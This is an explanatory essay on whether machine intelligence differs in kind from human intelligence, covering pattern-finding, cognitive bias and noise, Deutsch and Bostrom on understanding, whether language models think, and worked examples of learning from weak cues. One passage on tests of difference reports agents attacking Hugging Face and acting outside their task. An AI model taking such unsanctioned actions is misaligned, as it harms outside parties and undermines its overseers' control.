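# Is machine intelligence different in kind from human intelligence? Pattern-finding, consistency and risk

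## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. People have compared these systems with the human mind for as long as the field has existed, and mostly they have asked how much a machine can do. Some have asked what sort of intelligence it has, and they often make two observations. The first is that machines find patterns in more data than any person could hold in mind. The second is that machines are free of human irrationality, in that they do not flatter themselves, tire, or change their answer because someone has reworded the question. Together these observations amount to the claim that machine intelligence differs from ours in kind, not just in speed or size.

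The claim that machines find patterns humans cannot comes mostly from commentators of the past decade, who were looking at systems that already worked. The idea that machines are unbiased is older. It comes partly from psychologists who compared experts with formulas, and partly from writers who imagined machines that did not yet exist.

### Patterns beyond the human mind

Talk of AI finding patterns refers to machine learning, in which a programmer gives the computer examples and a procedure for adjusting to them, instead of writing out rules. For example, a very simple program might predict a flat's monthly rent by multiplying its floor area by 10 euros per square metre, which gives 500 euros for a flat of 50 square metres. If the real rent is 600 euros, the procedure raises the multiplier slightly, then adjusts it again for each of thousands of other flats until the errors stop shrinking.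 The multiplier is called a weight. A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, has millions or billions of weights in successive layers, each working on the results of the one before. Everything the network has learned is stored in these weights.

A pattern here is any regularity that lets a program predict one part of the data from another, whether or not it reflects a cause. Rents may fall with distance from the station because tenants value the train or because the shabbier buildings happen to be further out, but distance helps predict rent in either case. A person can grasp the effect of floor area on rent, and perhaps of area and distance together. Nobody can consider ten thousand such influences at once, because people can hold only a few items in working memory, the store of what they can keep in mind and work on.

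Several people have drawn a similar line between machine and human intelligence, including Geoffrey Hinton, who contrasts digital with biological intelligence. The boldest wording comes from *The Age of AI* (2021), by former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They start from cases such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and won with moves that grandmasters had never conceived, and halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with a neural network. They write that the AI used to find halicin detected "aspects of reality humans have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect". In another passage, which Krishna Kumar quotes in a review, they describe the logic of a trained system as "nonhuman and, in many ways, inscrutable to humans". They conclude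 that the role of human reason will change.

Anyone can check the claim that humans "have not detected" something by searching the record for somebody who already knew it. The claim that they "cannot detect" it is about the limits of human minds, and no number of discoveries settles it, since a chemist who missed something this year may see it next year with a hint and a better table of data. The word "perhaps" therefore matters in that sentence, but Kissinger tended to drop it when he spoke. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021) he talked of knowledge "well beyond human perception", and his reason was that AI produces extraordinary results without anyone knowing how they come about. That is a gap in explanation, which is more ordinary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how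 it acts, and nobody concluded that it was beyond human perception.

The book also draws on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that human knowledge extends only as far as the human way of perceiving allows. If so, a perceiver built differently might know things that humans cannot. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), a review for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Rotenberg replied that Kant also told his readers to have the courage to use their own understanding, and would hardly have welcomed rule by opaque machines. That objection applies to the book's recommendations about AI but does not refute its claim about perception. Rotenberg also found no trace in the book of Kissinger's warning, in a 2018 essay, that AI would make mistakes faster than people do, and bigger ones. This omission bears more directly on the claim about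 perception, because a program that picks up regularities no person has noticed may also pick up regularities that are not there, and from the outside the two can look alike.

Kissinger and his co-authors also do not promise a machine without bias. Rotenberg complains that they treat the replication of past discrimination in hiring, housing and sentencing as a minor matter because, in their view, bias is everywhere in society. Other writers did promise an unbiased machine, but they meant something else by "bias".

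### Machines without human irrationality

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm of logic, probability or choice. A standard example is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. They described a woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, but it cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Rating a combination as more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction error.

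A writer at Mind Matters (2025) rejects the diagnosis, blaming an obsession with the supposed precision of mathematics and computation for a whole literature on natural human stupidity. The objection is partly right, because a judgment is biased only relative to some norm. A person who takes "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist" breaks no law of probability by ranking "feminist bank teller" as more likely. But when the norm is clear and the person accepts it, violating it is a real error.

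In *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, lists ways in which machines could overtake people: speed, the capacity for long chains of sequential steps, size, rationality, and access to their own workings. On speed, he writes that nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and that a machine can transmit them about four million times faster. On rationality, he writes that human brains "do nothing like optimal belief formation or goal achievement", whereas engineers can build machines from the ground up on computable approximations of optimal Bayesian decision networks. He thought this was already a leading approach to designing artificial agents.

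A program of that type stores explicit probabilities for the states of the world it represents. When evidence arrives, it revises them by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It then calculates the average payoff of each available action, weighting each possible result by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average. If it did the sums exactly, it could not commit the conjunction error, even without training to avoid it. It would get the probability that Linda is a bank teller by adding the probability that she is a feminist bank teller to the probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist, and a sum of two probabilities is never smaller than either.

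The fullest list of human limitations that machines might avoid is in Kaj Sotala's survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Sotala distinguished two types of digital mind. An upload is a human mind copied into software, so it would start with our biases and have to edit them out. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) may instead be built on principles of computer science and have little or no resemblance to the human psyche. It "might never have the biases in the first place". The survey touches on risk when it suggests that an AGI might also exploit our biases.

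Sotala sorted the human handicaps into three groups:

- **Computational limits and false assumptions.** Faced with a hard question, people tend to answer an easier one without noticing. Someone who must say how much a company will have grown in five years may report how fast it has been growing so far, and so overlook whatever might stop the growth.
- **Human-centred biases.** People picture other minds, including God and AI, as if they were human, and they go on doing so after an experimenter has told them not to.
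- **Socially motivated thinking.** Evolution may have favoured beliefs that pay off socially even where they are false. A man who overrates his chances of success will find it easier to win allies.

The groups do not all support the same conclusion. For the first, Sotala cites evidence that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one saw it coming. He takes this as a sign that limited computing capacity causes at least some of our errors, in which case a person with more capacity would avoid them too. The second group suggests a possible disadvantage for machines as well as an advantage, because he grants that an AGI may start out with no good model of human beings. Socially motivated thinking seems the best candidate for something a machine would lack, provided nothing in how it was made gave it a reason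 to please. Sotala calls it an open question how far digital minds could realise these advantages, most of which depend on minds being easy to understand and modify.

Steve Omohundro gave a different argument for expecting machines to be rational. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems of any design will come to express their goals as utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how good it is, and will try to approximate the rational behaviour of economic theory. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) he treats any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement. If that is right, it matters little how rational a machine is at the start. But the argument applies only to a machine that can find and repair its own faults, and whose goals are definite enough to determine what counts as a fault.

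Computer scientists closer to working systems shared the ambition. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described their field as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, and suggested that AIs might respect idealised assumptions of rationality better than people do. However, in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with Harvard SEAS, his university's engineering school, Parkes said that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve optimally. Researchers had in effect solved one two-player version of poker after decades of work, but he expected perfect rationality to stay out of reach in many complex real-world settings.

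### From designed systems to learned ones

Most of these predictions were about systems whose designers would build rationality into them, but the systems that now dominate the field were developed differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the difference in *Grown, Not Crafted*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Modern AIs run as code on computers, they say, but nobody wrote their abilities line by line, as programmers do with traditional software.

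The central example is the language model, a neural network trained on text to predict the next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", it should put a high probability on "Paris". Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then give 408. Reasoning models have brought particular gains in mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

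This change of method supports the claim about patterns, which describes fitting weights to enormous amounts of data. But it removes the main support for the claim about irrationality. Muehlhauser's machine would avoid the conjunction error because of how it calculates, whereas a language model's method doesn't guarantee this. People wrote most of the text it learns from, and where people regularly misjudge a question like Linda's, a network that predicts their words accurately will predict the misjudgement too. The training data also includes textbooks that correct the error, and later training can make the error more or less likely. Researchers therefore have to test whether a language model shares a given human bias, because they can't infer it from the method.

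### Consistency and truth

Part of what people admire in the unbiased machine is inferential consistency, which means drawing conclusions that do not contradict one another, and drawing the same conclusion from equivalent statements of a problem. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation on hearing that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuses the same operation on hearing that 10 in 100 die. The patient has been inconsistent, because both descriptions give the same facts. Consistency does not require true beliefs, so a person can also be consistently wrong. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat, and who explains away every photograph and long-haul flight in a way that fits, may never contradict himself.

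The oldest evidence for machine superiority is largely evidence about consistency. Colin Camerer recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* that, since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, researchers have found that simple statistical models often predict better than experts. Kahneman (2019) describes a version of this result in his response to that chapter, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*. Clinicians each predict an outcome many times, and researchers fit a simple equation to each clinician's judgements without using the actual outcomes. The equation then predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does.

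The equation does better than the clinician because people are inconsistent and give different answers when they see the same case twice. The equation keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the evidence but removes the inconsistency. Suppose a clinician's scores are 2 points too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 3. Leaving aside luck in the outcomes themselves, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the scatter, or 4 + 9 = 13. A perfect imitation without the scatter has an error of only 4, though it still scores every patient 2 points too high.

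Kahneman concluded that most human error is noise, not bias, and that algorithms should replace people whenever possible. *In Praise of Computation* (2025), an article in Environmental and Resource Economics, states that algorithms show no noise but is more guarded about bias, describing them as "often" free from cognitive biases. The claim about noise holds for a fixed formula, which always returns the same output for the same input, but language models usually choose each piece of text with some randomness and may answer the same question in different ways.

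Each half of the claim therefore has to be judged against the systems that exist, with bias, noise and plain error kept apart. Even if either half is true, that may not amount to a difference in kind. Sotala reports Bach's objection that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would give them more power but not a new kind of power. A further question is whether any difference in kind affects the risks from advanced systems, or whether a machine with our kind of intelligence, only much faster and in many copies, would be just as dangerous.

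## What would make the difference one of kind rather than degree?

A difference between machine and human intelligence is one of degree if giving a person more time, memory or data would remove it, and one of kind if it would not. A pocket calculator multiplies six-digit numbers faster than any accountant, but this is a difference of degree because the accountant can get the same answers on paper with enough time. A homing pigeon seems to steer partly by the Earth's magnetic field, and extra time would not give a person that sense.

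Machine intelligence is harder to classify as different in kind or only in degree. A large enough difference in quantity may change how a mind works, and people disagree about how much a person with unlimited time and memory could understand.

### How limits shape a mind

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argued that three limits give human intelligence its character. People have limited time to learn, limited computation because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and limited communication because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Machines need not share these limits, so he expects them to have "a different flavor of intelligence".

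People have limited time, so they must learn from little data. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to see them all, and even a long life lasts less than a million hours. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on more than 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text. A person speaking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. People can learn from less because they have strong inductive biases, meaning whatever influences a learner's conclusions apart from the data. A newborn gazelle that can run almost at once has a very strong one. Engineers can often collect more data instead of searching for good inductive biases.

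People have limited computation, so they break problems into parts. Someone solving a Rubik's cube works through subgoals, such as finishing one side first, and uses a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences of turns. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. Mathematicians have established by heavy computation that no position needs more than 20, but the shortest solutions have little structure. Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table, whereas the human method fits in a short booklet. He explains some strange machine moves in the board game Go in the same way. Experts could not find the goal behind a move because the program was not using subgoals. It had picked the move most likely to bring a small advantage many steps later.

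This limit also accounts for some human irrationality. The rational agent of economics textbooks chooses only what to do. In the version Griffiths uses, called rational metareasoning, the agent also chooses how much to think, and picks the computation for which

expected payoff of the resulting action − cost of the computation

is highest. Suppose an hour spent comparing phone contracts saves a shopper 40 euros, and a second hour saves 2 euros more. If the shopper values an hour at 15 euros, one hour leaves a gain of 25 euros and two hours leave only 12, so it is rational to stop early and sometimes sign the slightly worse contract. A program that pays a cent an hour should keep going. The shopper and the program then behave differently even though both are following the same rule.

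People need teaching and language because their communication is limited. One machine can copy what it has learned directly into another, so a group of machines could do without either.

By the definition above, most of these are differences in degree. A person with a million years and enough paper could work out the shortest solution to any cube. But Griffiths's claim is about method. A mind that had never lacked time or memory would have had no reason to develop subgoals or rules of thumb, so it might approach a hard problem in a way no person would.

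The argument is weaker when applied to actual machines, partly because of points Griffiths himself makes. He says that human problems are a subset of the problems machines might face, so a machine under our constraints, such as a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth, may come to resemble us. He also suggests that evolution may have given people the equivalent of a machine's early training, which would make the gap in data smaller than 5,000 years of talking implies. Since he wrote, reasoning models have appeared that break problems into written intermediate steps, much as people do. Their developers pay for every step of computation, and the models learned from text by writers who had all three limits, so they can pick up habits that those limits produced in people.

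### Libraries and laboratories

A difference in kind would require more than exceeding what one person can hold in mind. Statistics, libraries and research institutes already let people do that, without being a different kind of intelligence. No physicist has read about every experiment in physics, and no engineer could build an airliner from memory.

Griffiths describes how a group can know more than its members. Suppose each villager holds one theory about when the river floods. Villagers whose theories best fit the recent floods attract the most pupils, and each pupil adopts the teacher's theory. In a large village, the share of people who hold a theory comes to approximate the probability that Bayes' rule would assign to it, even though no villager has calculated that probability or holds more than one theory. Computer scientists use the same procedure, called a particle filter, to spread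 a calculation over many small processors.

The objection succeeds against any argument from size alone, and it is close to Bach's objection about governments and universities. However, somebody usually understood each paper in an institute's library, even if nobody understood them all. No person wrote a neural network's weights, and perhaps nobody has ever understood even a part of what they hold. Market prices are a partial human precedent, since the price of wheat can reflect a drought that most buyers have never heard of. The difference in kind therefore depends on whether a person could understand what the machine has found, and the main theorists flatly disagree about that.

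### Could a person understand anything a machine can?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described three ways a machine could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, for reasons other than speed or the number of minds. Bostrom thought any one of them could eventually build the other two.

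Speed and numbers are matters of degree. For quality, Bostrom relied largely on a comparison with other animals. Even with a thousand years, a chimpanzee would not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If fairly modest changes to an ape's brain made that proof possible, further changes might let a machine grasp things that people never will. The astronomer Martin Rees has similarly suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

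The physicist David Deutsch argues that the difference cannot be one of kind. He builds on Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Each step is simple enough for a clerk to carry out with pencil and paper. Turing proved that a single universal machine could do what any other such machine does, if the other machine's table were written on its tape. Deutsch holds that universality is also a property of the physical world. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could emulate any physical object in any desired detail. Because a brain is a physical object and he takes thinking to be a form of computation, Deutsch (2019) concluded in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains can think anything an artificial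 general intelligence can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise both.

Deutsch's second argument is about explanation. It comes from a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted at the start of the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that computers can make up for people's limited speed and memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people also lacked something else that no aid could supply, part of the world would have no explanation that we could ever reach. Deutsch regards belief in such a limit as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the myth of Persephone.

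Deutsch thinks humans and apes differ in kind. In his view, apes copy useful behaviour without understanding what it is for, whereas people create explanations, an ability they acquired in a single jump. But he denies that there is a second jump to come. The comparison with animals cannot settle whether he is right, because one known jump does not show whether there will be another.

Even if a person could in principle do a language model's calculations by hand, no one would live long enough to finish them. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token it produces. A clerk who did one multiplication every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 32,000 years to produce a single token, or some 280 lifetimes of a million hours each. Even then, the clerk might not understand the calculation. A commenter in the forum discussion says that with endless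 time and paper he could probably compute the enormous number A(5,5) and still have no idea what to make of it. Another says that his kindergarten self could have done every symbol manipulation in Boolean logic, but would not have known why he was doing it, and could not have worked it out again once he forgot.

Deutsch could accept all of this, since his claim about explanation does not rest on computation alone. But the claim then needs other support, and here he is more tentative. He writes in the book, "My guess is that every AI is a person", and by "person" he means a general-purpose explainer.

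Working memory adds to the problem. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that it holds about four items. People get round this limit by packing detail into concepts, so a chess player who sees "a castled king" holds one item where a beginner holds several pieces and their squares. Packing works when a subject has structure. If a prediction depends on ten thousand small influences that do not form groups, a person can write them all down but cannot reduce them to four items. Deutsch can fairly reply that a machine holding such a list has not explained anything either. That reply is less convincing when a pattern has structure but its smallest unit is a relation among fifty things at once, because a mind that could hold fifty items might find the pattern obvious.

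In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) gives an apparent proof, against Deutsch, that a human mind could never fully understand some possible minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle, a human mind could not match each state of such a mind with a separate state of its own. This standard for understanding is too strict. Physicists can explain why water freezes, even though nobody could keep track of all the possible arrangements of the molecules in a glass of it. Yampolskiy himself says later in the paper that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the output with high accuracy, which does not require tracking every state.

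Universality is therefore well supported as a claim about which calculations a person could carry out, but it is a conjecture as a claim about what people could understand. Neither claim is of much use to an unmodified person with eighty years to live. The definition of a difference in kind allows for extra memory, so if a person with added hardware came to understand the fifty-way relation, that would show the difference was one of degree. Until somebody builds the hardware, the difference may have the same practical effect as a difference in kind.

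Deutsch's claim of equality also covers only machines that create explanations. In 2019 he thought no existing program did. His main example was the chess engine, which improves as programmers restrict its search more tightly to a goal it cannot question. On that view, the machines of the time differed from us in kind because they lacked the ability to create explanations.

### Intelligence without a single scale

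When Bostrom describes vastly smarter minds, he assumes that minds can be ranked. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejected this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody ranks it above people for that. Yampolskiy quotes a more formal version from Ivan Havel, who imagined a space with one axis for every conceivable ability and each mind as a point in it. Yampolskiy adds that no universal test of intelligence exists and that IQ tests are heavily biased against non-human minds.

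*An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of the company's own systems. It describes the intelligence produced by scaling up neural networks as "not directly comparable to human intelligence" (Pachocki, 2026). A system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match them all. As it surpasses more of them, it becomes harder to say how capable it is. Current training methods make its abilities more uneven, because they generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

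Some comparisons are possible even without a single scale. Suppose a person scores 4 for arithmetic and 6 for tact, and a machine scores 9 and 2. Which of them is smarter depends on how much one cares about tact. If the machine's tact score rises to 7, it is better at both, and it comes out smarter however the two are weighted. So Kelly's argument counts against calling machines smarter than people only while machines remain worse at something that matters. Pachocki seems to see this, because in the same essay he writes of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves".

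An uneven profile of abilities is also weak evidence of a difference in kind. A violinist and a tax lawyer have very different abilities, but each could have learned some of the other's trade. Pachocki's better reason for calling machine intelligence "alien" is its origin. He says it arises from a fundamentally different process, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as people do. Two minds could score identically on every test so far and still respond differently to the next unfamiliar case.

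### Do language models think at all?

Some philosophers think the comparison fails because language models have no thoughts to compare with ours. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) give an "argument from rationality". They argue that thinkers are by nature rational, but that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT does not think. Their argument allows for ordinary human bias, since it requires thinkers to get their inferences right only for the most part.

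*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) reports Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT would be irrational, even though it often gives correct answers, because its evidence would consist of statistical facts about words while its conclusions would be about the world. It would be moving from "the word 'Canberra' often follows 'the capital of Australia is'" to the belief that Canberra is the capital. Stoljar and Zhang think this confuses words with the things they stand for. That seems too strict. People write "Canberra" there mostly because Canberra is the capital, so the statistics of their sentences are some evidence about Australia.

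Gottlieb and colleagues reject the other premise, arguing that a thinker that reasoned badly every time would still be reasoning. A pupil who gets a step wrong in a maths problem, for example, has still taken a step. On this view, if language models are irrational, they still think.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that any thinking language models do is purely associative, rather than bad reasoning. In an inference, one thought supports the next, as when someone sees wet ground and concludes that it rained. In an association, one thought merely triggers another, as "Paris" may bring "France" to mind. They distinguish the two by what it takes to break the link. Reasons do not break associations, so a person who fell ill after eating fish may feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that the fish was harmless. An association can instead be broken by extinction, in which the smell comes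 repeatedly without the illness, or by counterconditioning, in which it comes with something pleasant.

They then classify the ways of changing a language model's behaviour. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", further training on ordinary text, where the words rarely meet, weakens the link, which they count as extinction. Training on human ratings is counterconditioning, because it discourages some responses and encourages others. Adjusting the randomness of the output is more like putting an electrode in a brain, since it does not act on any particular link.

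In a conversation, a user can give a model a reason and watch it change its answer. A model given 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look much like association, but they deny that it is a response to reasons. They argue that acting for a reason requires believing it, that a model's beliefs would be in its weights, and that the weights do not change during a conversation.

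This last step is the weakest. At the start of the paper they count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a passing judgement need not change the weights. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument, accept its conclusion and forget it ten minutes later, and nobody would say that the person had only associated ideas. The activity inside a language model changes with every word a user types, so if the model makes temporary judgements, they could be in that activity. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the more generous view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), where they argue that three familiar objections to machine understanding fail, including the objections that these systems only parrot statistics and that they rely on memorisation.

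If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, the difference is one of kind, because people associate and infer, while the machine would only associate. That is not the difference admirers of machine intelligence have in mind. Whether or not they are right, the argument depends on what one means by belief, so it cannot be used to predict where a given system will succeed or fail.

### Three tests

It is more useful to take one ability of a machine at a time and ask three questions about it.

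One test is whether a person could do the same task with more time and memory. By Turing's argument, a person nearly always could if the task runs on a digital computer, so the test is mostly useful for keeping people from mistaking speed for a deeper difference. It helps to say how much time the person would need, because a task that would take a long weekend is quite different in practice from one that would take 32,000 years, even though both differ from the machine's performance only in degree.

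One test is whether people could learn what a machine has found once they are shown it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases that people tend to confuse when they call AI alien. In the first, a machine proposes a scientific idea that no human researcher was likely to think of but that researchers can follow once they see it, so the machine was ahead only in finding the idea. In the second, the machine relies on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Whether trained models do this is an open question. People can check a result without learning from it, as when someone confirms that twenty turns solve a Rubik's cube and knows no more about cubes afterwards. They have learned a pattern when they can apply it to a new case without the machine.

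One sign of a difference in kind would be that the machine's errors and generalisation follow a different plan from a human's. Two pupils may both get 90 questions right out of 100, one missing the ten hardest and the other missing ten that include 2 + 3. A teacher would suspect that the second pupil was not doing arithmetic as the class had learned it. Pachocki describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Human employees can also obey a rule and ignore its purpose, so a single case does not establish a different plan. A fair comparison would measure the machine's errors against the whole range of human errors, and would first give both sides the same experience, in case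 the difference comes only from the data. No person can read 400 billion tokens, so in practice researchers have to look for problems that are new to both.

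## How does machine learning find patterns too large for a person to hold in mind?

A neural network learns much as the rent program did, by correcting itself after each error, but it changes all its weights slightly at once. Nobody tells it which patterns to look for, and the procedure doesn't name the ones it finds.

### Learning by small corrections

A spam filter might have one weight for each word in the dictionary, all starting at zero. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and converts the total into a probability that the email is spam. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

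Suppose the first email is spam and contains the words "free" and "holiday". The filter gave 0.5 when the right answer was 1, so the error is 0.5. The learning procedure multiplies the error by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result to the weight of every word in the email, which raises the weights of "free" and "holiday" to 0.05. The next email is genuine and contains "holiday" and "rota". The filter now gives about 0.51 when the right answer is 0, so both words' weights fall by about 0.05. That leaves "free" at 0.05, "holiday" near zero and "rota" at about −0.05.

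After a few hundred thousand emails, each weight settles roughly where the upward and downward corrections balance. A word that is only slightly more common in spam gets a small positive weight. The filter stores tens of thousands of these small weights, and its programmer doesn't have to guess which words matter.

In a network with many layers, most weights affect the prediction only by way of other weights, so it is less obvious which way to move them. The standard method, backpropagation, starts from the error in the output and works backwards one layer at a time. For each weight it calculates a slope, meaning how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Then every weight moves at once:

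new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A weight deep inside a language model helps predict text about both cooking and French grammar, and training adjusts it to correct errors in both, so it seldom corresponds to a single fact. Each fact also usually involves many weights.

A language model's error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The average error over a long text is the log-perplexity, or loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

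*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks these numbers for Pythia-160m, a small language model. Its perplexity on text outside its training data fell from about 63,000 after the first training step to about 50 at the end. Its score rose from chance to 74% on a grammar test that required it to give the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Nobody had taught the model grammar rules, but grammar helps to predict the next word.

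*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this kind of pattern-finding as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. They are equivalent because anyone with a good predictor can shrink a file by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Any regularity that makes the next token slightly easier to guess saves a fraction of a bit, which adds up over trillions of tokens. Training can therefore pick up regularities that are too weak for anybody to bother with.

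OpenAI's models have recently been getting better at predicting code much faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the company's figures for 13 models, which it had tested on a fixed sample of its own code that was kept out of training. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that the models assign to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. However, the sample covers only one company's code, and a fall in log-perplexity does not show whether a model had more data or made better use of it.

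### Ten thousand weak cues

An invented example shows how much a learner can gain by combining weak regularities. Suppose a doctor wants to tell two equally common conditions apart and has many measurements, each slightly higher, on average, in patients with one of the conditions. The difference, d, is only 0.05 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures the spread among patients with the same condition. If men and women differed in height by that much, men would be three or four millimetres taller.

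If each measurement follows a bell curve and its noise is independent of the noise in the others, the best possible accuracy with n cues is

Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Adding up n cues makes the gap between the two groups n times as wide, but the spread grows only by √n because independent noise partly cancels out. The 2 is there because the best cut-off lies halfway between the groups.

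One cue gives an accuracy of 51%, barely better than tossing a coin. Four cues, about as many items as working memory holds on Cowan's estimate, give 52%. Ten thousand cues give 99.4%. A doctor who tried the cues four at a time would reasonably conclude that they were useless, so the number of cues considered together can determine whether the pattern is found.

Now suppose that every measurement comes from the same scanner, and that its sensor drifts from one patient to the next, pushing all of a patient's readings up or down together. The noise in any two cues then has a correlation, ρ, which here is only 0.01. In place of d√n, the separation between the groups becomes

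d√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

and the accuracy with 10,000 cues drops to about 60%.

| Number of cues | Accuracy with independent noise | Accuracy with a noise correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 60% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 60% |

Adding more readings does not cancel out the drift, so even an unlimited number would be no more informative than 100 independent cues. Going from 10,000 cues to a million raises the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas adding 100 cues from a second scanner with its own unrelated drift would raise it to 62%. An exact record of the first scanner's drift has no diagnostic value by itself, but subtracting it from the readings would bring the accuracy back to 99.4%. One measurement of the right sort may therefore help much more than a large amount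 of extra data of the same sort.

The formulas assume that the doctor already knows which way each cue points, and a doctor has to see many patients to learn this. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made the point that a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who had seen a thousand would miss, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

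The example supports his claim. With a thousand patients, half of them with each condition, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference for a single cue by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is more than the true difference of 0.05. With 100 million patients, the typical shift is 0.0002. But a program can classify patients well without a reliable estimate for every cue. After 1,600 patients, a simple program that weighted each cue by its measured difference would have about one cue in six pointing the wrong way. If the noise were independent, the program would still classify about 96% of new patients correctly, because the cues it had wrong would mostly carry small weights.

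### How much text people and models take in

Estimates of how much language a person encounters vary widely. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, puts the figure at under 100 million words by age 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same earlier research to a range of 100 million to 1 billion. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of about 350 million for someone of college age. At 30,000 words a day, a person would encounter just under 900 million words in 80 years.

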